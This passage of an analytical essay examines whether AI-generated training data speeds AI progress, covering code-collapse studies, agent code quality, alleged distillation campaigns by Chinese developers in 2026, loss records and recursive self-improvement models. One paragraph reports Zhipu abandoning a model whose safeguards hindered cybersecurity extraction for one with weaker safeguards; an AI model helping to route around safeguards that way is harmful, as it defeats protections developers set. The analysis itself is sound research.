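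The effect of any such filter on the training data follows from a simple relation:

share of a program after review = share before review × its chance of approval / average chance of approval

If a model's approval rate is the same for everything it tends to write, the last two terms cancel. Song and colleagues proved that training with such a review is then identical to training without one.

They conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model. That may be right, but their scores only weakly support it. Self-judging gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and on MBPP+ two models did best with no review. The outside checks were also much weaker than those a serious developer would use. They tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive, but never whether it solved the problem. Only 12% of a sample of 500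 programs from the compile run ran without error, largely because most of the others called libraries that were not installed. Amin and colleagues used a far stricter filter in their experiment, where selecting correct answers turned a loss into a gain.

None of the runs trained a model on human code for the same number of steps, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the damage. The size of the drop is also suspicious. With the compile rule, the Qwen model's MBPP+ score fell from 58.2% to 4.5% in one round and then partly recovered, which does not look like a gradual loss of variety. In Nakamura and colleagues' prose experiment, where a control run ruled out the training settings as the cause, the models lost less than two points in three rounds.

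The team also tested adding 250 fresh verified programs to each round's selection. The model ended with 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% when it trained only on its own filtered programs. This seems to contradict the theory that fresh data slows collapse, but the fresh programs were only a 5% share, and the result appears to rest on a single run. The main runs had no fresh human code, and no model learned from a stronger one. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on weak filters, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if a top model wrote the code and a thorough test suite checked it.

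### What happens to AI code after people merge it

Model-written code in real projects goes through more checks than the programs in that experiment, and its quality is much closer to that of human code. Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, recording when a later commit changed or removed each one. Overall, lines written by agents were about as likely to last as lines written by people.

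Agents' code was changed for different reasons than people's. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After adjusting for the project and the kind of file, Xia and Miller estimated that the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agents, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 112%. An automatic scanner also produced 14% more security warnings per line for agents' commits, and the rate of severe warnings was 51% higher.

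Code review seems to reduce the maintenance burden of agents' code relative to people's. This relative burden was about 6% heavier for every additional 10 percentage points of a project's pull requests that were merged without review. This is a correlation, and projects that review less may also differ in other ways.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar gap in whole pull requests. They searched for later pull requests that fixed a mistake in an earlier one within 30 days, and used human judges and a language model to confirm the matches. Among pull requests merged up to late May 2025, 3.7% of agents' needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's.

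Khosravani and Mockus report more favorable results. Programmers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. When a person fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But this second measure counts only fixes by people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to their own pull requests, so a count of human fixes would miss most of an agent's mistakes.

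A mistake does less harm in training once somebody has fixed it, because a corpus built from a project's current files contains the corrected version. The history of the fix can also help train a model to repair code. Flaws that nobody notices, such as duplicated functions and security holes, are more worrying. These studies may also understate the gap between agents and people, because some of the code they count as human is probably unmarked agent work.

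### How flaws in training code reach the next model

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether flaws in the code a model is trained on lead to flaws in the code it writes. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from a public corpus and scanned them with Semgrep, a program that looks for patterns linked to security holes, errors and poor practice. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and just under 1% more had invalid syntax.

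The team fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the full set and another on the set without the flagged and invalid functions. Each model then wrote 551,000 functions from the same descriptions. The scanner flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The two models were about equally good at writing functions that did what was described.

By this measure, each percentage point of flawed functions in the training set accounted for about 0.74 points of flawed functions in the output. We can combine this with Xia and Miller's result, which came from the same scanner, to estimate the effect of training on agents' code. Suppose agents wrote half of a training corpus, and their half contained 14% more flawed functions than the human half. The overall share of flawed functions would rise from 4.98% to about 5.33%, and the next model's share would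 rise by about a quarter of a point. The two studies count flaws differently, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the current quality gap between agents and people would do little damage in one round of training.

Improta and colleagues used the same scanner to clean the data and to grade the results, which limits what the experiment can show. Most of the scanner's rules concern security, so it would miss most bad design. The cleaner data made the second model's code tidier but did not make the model noticeably better at solving problems. If stronger models mainly write tidier public code, later models trained on it may also write tidier code without becoming much more capable.

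### Whether a stronger author makes better training code

None of these studies compares code written by stronger models with code written by weaker ones. This is a serious gap because Robbes and colleagues consider the underlying model the biggest contributor to an agent's performance.

The closest available evidence compares tools rather than models. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found confirmed fixes for 5.5% of Codex's pull requests and 3.2% of Claude Code's, but the second figure is based on only two fixes among 63 pull requests. In Khosravani and Mockus' data, programmers undid commits by OpenHands more often than human commits, and commits by another tool, Aider, much less often. People use these tools for different projects, and one tool may run several models. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues leave the comparison of models to future research. Much of the code in these studies also dates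 from 2025, when agents were far weaker than in late 2026.

Song and colleagues' experiment does not provide the missing evidence either, because its four models differed in strength but each learned only from its own programs. A clean test would change only which model wrote the training data, as the first section described. For code, it would also need a version in which each model contributed solutions to every problem it could solve, since using equal amounts of checked code could hide the stronger model's ability to solve more problems.

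No one has run such a test, so the carry-over rate *r* for code is unknown, but it is probably higher for code that AI developers generate with their own models than for code they crawl. Other material dilutes the top model's output in public repositories, as it does on the rest of the web. A developer can instead have its strongest model work on copies of real projects and train the next model on the changes that pass demanding tests.

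## Who gains when companies train on rivals' models

The developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from, so it has to improve its model in other ways, such as search, checking and research. A developer that is behind can do all of this and also train on the leader's output. Distillation between companies may therefore bring followers closer to the leader without producing a model stronger than the leader's.

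### Why followers gain more than leaders

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the leader improves by 10 points every generation. A follower starts 30 points behind and gains 5 points a generation through its own work. It then uses distillation to close a share *c* of the remaining distance to the leader's previous model. The gap between the two companies' newest models changes as follows:

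| Share closed, *c* | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no distillation) | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | grows by 5 each time |
| 0.5 | 30 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 16.9 | levels off at 15 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 10.6 | levels off near 10.6 |

The leader gains 10 points a generation in every row. If *c* is 0.5, the follower gains 17.5 points in the first generation and 13.8 in the second, then slows toward the leader's 10. Someone who tracked only the follower would see a burst of progress, even though the best model was improving no faster than before.

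The long-run gap in this example is:

gap = *k* × leader's gain + ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (leader's gain − follower's own gain)

Here *k* is the age of the follower's teacher in generations, which is 1 in the table. The first term comes from this delay, and even perfect imitation can't remove it. The second comes from imperfect imitation. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to make faster progress than the leader through its own work.

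CNAS, a think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese developers "lock in gains" with each generation of US models they distill (CNAS, 2026). In the example, the follower keeps the points it has gained, but it would start to fall behind again if it lost access to the leader's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

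A follower would depend less on the leader if a distilled model also helped with the follower's research. CNAS notes that the Chinese company MiniMax has said its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If such help raised the follower's own gain from 5 points to 10, the long-run gap in the middle row would fall from 15 points to 10.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, Fortune (2026) reported. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies described distillation as the core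 of the companies' development strategy and said it had made training a frontier model faster and cheaper.

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, but the agencies allege that DeepSeek also used the output of US models to train R1 and V3. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies claim that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

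Anthropic published more detailed figures the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main purposes, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long agent tasks for Qwen models |
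| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning for its models, and answers for its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning, and answers for its own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning up reasoning it had already collected for GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Turning its users' conversations and coding sessions into training data |

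These counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different lengths of time. If Alibaba's campaign lasted all three months, DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's, although its total was a twelfth as large. Some of the increase since February may also be due to better detection.

Zhipu and Alibaba used Claude for more than imitation. Zhipu had it judge other models' answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and to study model designs. This help may matter more than imitation in the long run, because a model trained on tasks and tests can find solutions its teacher model never produced.

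Anthropic can count the requests to its own service, but it has to infer much of what other companies did with the answers. It also has a commercial interest in stopping them. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the agencies' notice responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*.

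Chinese developers' own documents show that some of them have trained on American models' output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models.

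A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The documents show that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distill American models.

Some of these projects had goals other than catching up with the frontier. For a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organize such teams. A company that wants a cheap model for one job can train it on an older model's outputs, but a company that wants to match the leaders needs outputs from their newest models.

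### How much a rival's output helps

A company that pays for access to a rival's model usually gets written answers without the probabilities behind them. One view is that this removes most of the benefit of training on the answers, because the probabilities contain much information. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student model trained on a teacher model's probabilities learned to recognize the digit 3 without seeing an example of it.

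The opposing view is that written answers pass on the same information, only less efficiently. Suppose the teacher chooses each token at random according to its own probabilities *p*, and the student assigns probabilities *q*. The student's average training loss is then:

average of −log *q*(token written) = −Σ *p*(token) × log *q*(token)

The right-hand side is the loss for a student that sees all of the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.12, the word appears in about 12% of similar passages, and a student with enough examples can learn that rate. Rare words are harder to learn from examples. A word with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 similar passages, while a student that sees the probabilities could learn about it from a single passage.

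The experiments suggest that written answers are enough for useful training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned only from R1's written examples, and it clearly beat the version trained with reinforcement learning alone. But that student was far smaller than its teacher, so the result doesn't show how much a company would gain if its model were large and nearly equal to the teacher. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from Microsoft, also warns that the apparent benefits of new datasets often shrink as computing budgets grow.

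Judging by Anthropic's counts, the amount of text was probably not the main limit. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used, but the two units are not equivalent, because an agent can go through dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that the student model improved in subjects that the exchanges barely covered. It gave no figures for either finding.

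Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. The NSA's announcement of the notice, republished in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, says the practice lets Chinese models "continually close the technology gap" without the usual research costs. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this in the same article, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

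Both sides have reasons to favor their own account. To settle the question, a Chinese developer would have to train the same model with and without the outputs of American models and publish the scores. The number of exchanges a company collects doesn't show how much they helped, because it may collect far more than it needs or use much of the data badly.

### A model trained without an outside teacher

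Microsoft tried to train a model without rivals' output. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a reasoning model that has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. One of the team's principles was that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft accepts that distillation is faster, but argues that imitated abilities are too hard to steer and not robust enough for long reinforcement learning.

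The company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human material. It used no synthetic data from language models at this stage, tried to remove AI-written text from what it had collected, and avoided public training datasets, which may contain other models' output. It then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, math and code, and again used no distillation data. The model began reinforcement learning without any earlier training on examples of written-out reasoning.

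Some AI text probably remained in the pretraining data, since no filter catches all of it. If 6% of the pages were AI-written, a detector that caught 72% of them would still leave about 2%, which is too little to explain the model's abilities.

Microsoft still used the new model's own output in training. It used self-distillation during reinforcement learning and trained three specialists, one in science and math, one in coding and tool use, and one in helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities in one model. *MAI-Thinking-1* is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a strong model must learn from a rival's model, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without model-written training data.

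The finished MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 math competition, 94.5% on the 2026 edition, 87.7% on the coding test LiveCodeBench and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. By Microsoft's own assessment, its model is among the strongest of similar size in science, math and coding, and is competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model, so MAI-Thinking-1 did not reach the frontier.

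The results show that a company that is behind can get fairly close to the leaders without training on another company's model, if it has enough computing power and data. Microsoft pretrained the model on about 8,000 high-end chips. A company with fewer chips would have more reason to distill, which fits the former Alibaba engineer's explanation. But the results don't show whether distillation would have made Microsoft's model better or worse, because there is no distilled version to compare it with.

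### What restricts the channel

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but companies can limit it by contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission, according to AsiaOne. Such terms probably matter most to companies that US courts can easily reach. In July, US officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model output could in some cases be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against such theft but made no firm commitments.

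Developers can also make their models' output less useful to rivals. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which Anthropic says is less valuable for training another model. This could hold rivals back considerably, since a large student model in Li and colleagues' experiment did much better when trained on long, self-correcting solutions than on short ones. But Anthropic found that several Chinese developers had obtained fuller reasoning anyway.

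The three US agencies also suggest defending against distillers by subtly changing the answers that suspected ones receive, without telling them. The Next Web points out that if a company suspected the wrong customer, that customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

If one company restricts its model, a rival may simply train on a different one. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

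Not releasing a model is the most effective restriction. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. In the earlier example, hiding enough reasoning to cut *c* from 0.9 to 0.5 widens the long-run gap by about 4 points, while making the follower learn from a model one generation older widens it by 10. The leader can still use a withheld model to train its next one, as Anthropic did when it used output from commercially unreleased models for Claude Opus 5, but it gives up the income from selling access.

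### When leaders can learn from rivals

Leaders and followers are harder to tell apart when different companies lead in different subjects, because a company with the best model overall can still find a better teacher for one language or task. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). OpenAI's training data for GPT-6 Astra also includes some output from third-party models.

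Suppose one company's model scores 90 in code and 70 in math, while another's scores 70 in code and 90 in math. If each learns from the other and closes half the gap in its weaker subject, both reach 80 in that subject, and their averages rise from 80 to 85. The best overall model has improved, but the best score in each subject is still 90.

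## How much the loop could add to the pace of AI progress

Learning from rivals' models mostly helps developers who are behind, so the pace of progress at the frontier depends on how much of a leading model's advantage passes to its own successors and how long each round of the loop takes.

### How long each route takes

Text on the public web returns slowly. A company has to release the model, people have to publish what they write with it, and a crawler has to find the pages before anyone can train on them. A company that generates its own data skips most of these steps and can start before release, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. The dates in this example are invented:

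| Step | Public web | Company's own pretraining data | Company's own post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finished | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Model released | March 2027 | not needed | not needed |
| Typical text published, or generated and checked | September 2027 | March 2027 | February 2027 |
| Crawler collects the page | November 2027 | not needed | not needed |
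| Developer finishes filtering | December 2027 | included above | included above |
| Pretraining ends | March 2028 | June 2027 | already done |
| Successor finished | May 2028 | August 2027 | April 2027 |
| Length of the round | 16 months | 7 months | 3 months |

The company could complete two rounds of pretraining or five of post-training in the time one round through the web takes. Most of the delay comes from waiting for people to publish. The steps after crawling can take only about four months, since OpenAI was still collecting pages for GPT-6 Astra about that long before its release.

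Whether faster rounds speed up long-run progress depends on the carry-over rate *r*. Suppose compute, algorithms and human data add 10 points a year however often the company trains. If *r* is below 1, the length of a round changes only how soon the pace levels off. At a rate of 0.3, the pace reaches 13 points a year after one round, which takes 16 months through the web and 3 months through post-training. If *r* is above 1, the pace keeps rising, so the length of a round matters far more. At a rate of 1.1, one round through the web raises the pace to 21 points a year, while five rounds of post-training raise it to 77 points a year in slightly less time.

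### The loss record of 2026

The most striking sign of faster progress comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposing that developers use this measure for shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of such probabilities over a whole text. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to that average, and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30.

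GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens, respectively.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to a record of pretraining loss for 13 models, leaving one internal model out of the fit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

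The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which creates some doubt about what the curve measures. Training on more code would lower the loss on this sample without improving the model equally elsewhere. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the sample, later models trained on similar output would also predict it more easily. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. It also says the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

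Even if the acceleration is real, the curve doesn't show how much of it came from synthetic data. The timing would fit a data loop, because GPT-6 Astra learned partly from the output of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But for a loop alone to make progress 7.1 times as fast within three rounds, *r* would have to jump to about 1.4, assuming it had been zero before and the base gain stayed the same. None of the experiments on rewritten text suggests a rate anywhere near that.

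Synthetic data could have contributed to AI progress without any loop. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, adding rephrased text made pretraining several times faster. A developer that adopted such a method in 2026 would see its loss fall quickly, even if a small, old model did all the rephrasing. This improvement would happen once, and switching to a stronger generator would not necessarily produce another.

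LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim this is certainly right, but treats it as the default until there is a better explanation. It fits the long flat stretch in the record, since Don't Worry About the Vase found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

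Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the loop has the best prospects and where search and checking contribute most. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that the measure does not depend on this stage of training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that when loss is held fixed, open reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall. A data loop could therefore have a large effect in post-training but barely change pretraining loss.

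### Why a faster trend doesn't identify the cause

Gains in measured ability are also hard to attribute to a cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. People attributed Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning, but that Anthropic got it about a year later.

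Epoch AI, the research organization behind the index, notes that several things changed together when reasoning models appeared. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out their reasoning and used more computing power for each answer. One of the four measures Epoch examined showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on this setup.

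Google DeepMind's statements about how much AI speeds up its progress seem to conflict. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. In November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in improving AI was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

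Both statements could be true, because three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after the October report, and because AI help can keep progress steady when improvements are getting harder to find. Faisal's article lists generating training data as one form of this help, along with designing models, tuning settings and debugging, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.

The recurrence shows why no trend can settle the question. Suppose a company's gain per generation rises from 10 points to 20 and stays there. Three very different causes would produce this result:

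| Base gain per generation | Carry-over rate *r* | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

Even the line between data and research can be hard to draw. An agent that designs a better filter for web pages has done research, although the result is a better corpus, while a model that writes a million worked problems for training has contributed data. A practical test would be to have a weaker model write the same kind of text under the same instructions. Any benefit that remained would come from the instructions, and only the part that disappeared would count toward *r*.

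Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better data and better model-building recipes each improved training efficiency. They took a public corpus and a public recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations from different years. Over the period, better corpora made training 12.0 times as efficient (a factor of about 1.5 a year), while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (about 1.2 a year). The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

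This makes data important enough to affect forecasts, but Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. The gains came from larger crawls and better extraction and filtering. Patel and Han also warn that these improvements may matter less for large models, which is consistent with Mohri and colleagues' results. They cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error. AI could therefore speed up progress in data even if *r* stayed at zero.

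### The supply of human text

People usually argue for synthetic data by pointing to a shortage of human text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The 30 trillion tokens Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1 are equal to about a tenth of that stock.

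If synthetic text can replace the missing human text, it prevents a slowdown, which is valuable but not the same as speeding up progress. Patel and Han say that if synthetic data is a poor substitute, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they say they have no active reason to expect this.

### Models of self-sustaining acceleration

Economists have tried to calculate when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. In the central loop of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is:

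return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from better algorithms

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, meaning that making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on the ECI. For the product to exceed 1, one extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

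They estimate that each additional point in a model's score has actually raised productivity by at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. They think the staff's fourfold figure is probably too high, and productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over those 16 points to meet the threshold. However, they expect the gain per point to increase, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

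In the basic version, data appears only as a possible bottleneck. A richer version includes an indirect data loop, in which more capable AI models increase revenue or economic output, and this pays for or generates more data. Neither version has a term for an AI model writing its successor's training text. That contribution may still be included under algorithmic progress, because researchers often count better data there. Epoch AI, for example, counts data filtering this way.

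We can add a direct data loop by treating *r* as its strength. The ECI works like a logarithm of capability in this model, so the strengths of the two loops add up, and the long-run pace is:

pace = *b* / (1 − strength of research loop − *r*)

Here *b* is the pace from everything except the two loops. A fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points gives the research loop a strength of about 0.56, and a twofold increase gives 0.28. The table shows how much faster long-run progress would be than with the same research loop and no data loop:

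| Strength of research loop | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% faster | 25% faster | 43% faster |
| 0.28 | 16% faster | 38% faster | 71% faster |
| 0.56 | 29% faster | 83% faster | 214% faster |

A modest data loop could therefore matter a lot if AI already speeds up research substantially. With the research loop at 0.56, a data loop with an *r* of 0.44 would bring the total to 1, enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although neither loop could produce it alone. These figures are sensitive to small errors, and when the total is close to 1, the pace takes many rounds to approach its long-run level. The total may also count some of AI's help twice, because some of the staff's extra productivity probably went into preparing data.

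The inputs are uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all of training. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. If research effort grew faster, the threshold would rise again.

Bottlenecks are the strongest objections to a lasting acceleration. Some algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so they help little without more computing power. Agents may also find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues think better data filtering is probably a one-time boost, but that post-training data may be easier to expand and automate, partly because AI could help design the tasks that models practice on. They also think progress would probably accelerate first on tasks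 that are easy to check, such as mathematics and software. A data loop that depends on verifiers would also favor those tasks.

Neither side has a decisive argument. In a note by two of the paper's authors, METR (2026) lists these bottlenecks but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Published forecasts vary widely, partly because they predict different things. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, AI automates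 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. None of these numbers is an estimate of *r*, and a forecaster could accept any of them while believing *r* is close to zero.

### An experiment that would measure the rate

A developer could measure *r* directly by training otherwise identical models on synthetic data from generators of different tiers. The procedure would be:

1. Choose a weaker and a stronger generator whose scores differ by, say, 10 points.
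2. Give both the same source pages, problems, instructions and computing budget, and put their output through the same verifier.
3. Train one group of students on each generator's output, with the same human text, training settings and total number of tokens.
4. Let each group's best-matched student, one with a score near the group's average, write the synthetic data for the next round in that group.
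5. Repeat for several generations without changing the human text or the training method.

The difference between the groups is more informative than their scores. Everything in the base is the same for both, so it cancels out when we subtract one score from the other:

gap after *n* rounds = original gap × *r*^*n*

| Carry-over rate *r* | Original gap | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
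| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 |

A few years of ordinary progress can look similar whether the rate is 0.9 or 1.1, but here the gap shrinks at 0.9 and grows at 1.1. Each group would need several students to average out chance. If scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, four students per group would be enough to estimate the first-round rate to within about 0.07.

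The students should be at least as large as the generators, because results from small students are weak evidence about a leading model's successor. A third group trained only on human text would show whether synthetic data helps at all. As with code, the experiment would need a version in which each generator contributes everything it can solve within its computing budget, and ordinary human text could fill any remaining space in the weaker group's corpus.

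To separate data from research help, the developer could add the kind of grid that Patel and Han used. One set of runs would use a training method that people developed with an older model's help, and another a method developed with a newer model's help. The developer would train on each model's synthetic data under both methods. With invented scores, the results might be:

| Training method | Older model wrote the data | Newer model wrote the data |
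|---|---|---|
| Developed with the older model | 50 | 53 |
| Developed with the newer model | 56 | 61 |

The newer model's data adds 3 points under the older method and 5 under the newer one, while its research help adds 6 points without that data and 8 with it. The extra 2 points appear only when the data and the research help are combined, so a developer that tested the data only under the older method would underestimate its value.

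Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish figures including their spending on data. Spending would indicate the size of the channel but not its effect. A company could run the experiment on models much smaller than its largest and publish *r* without revealing its data or methods. Because *r* might differ at full scale, the company would need to test several model sizes and check whether *r* rises or falls with size.
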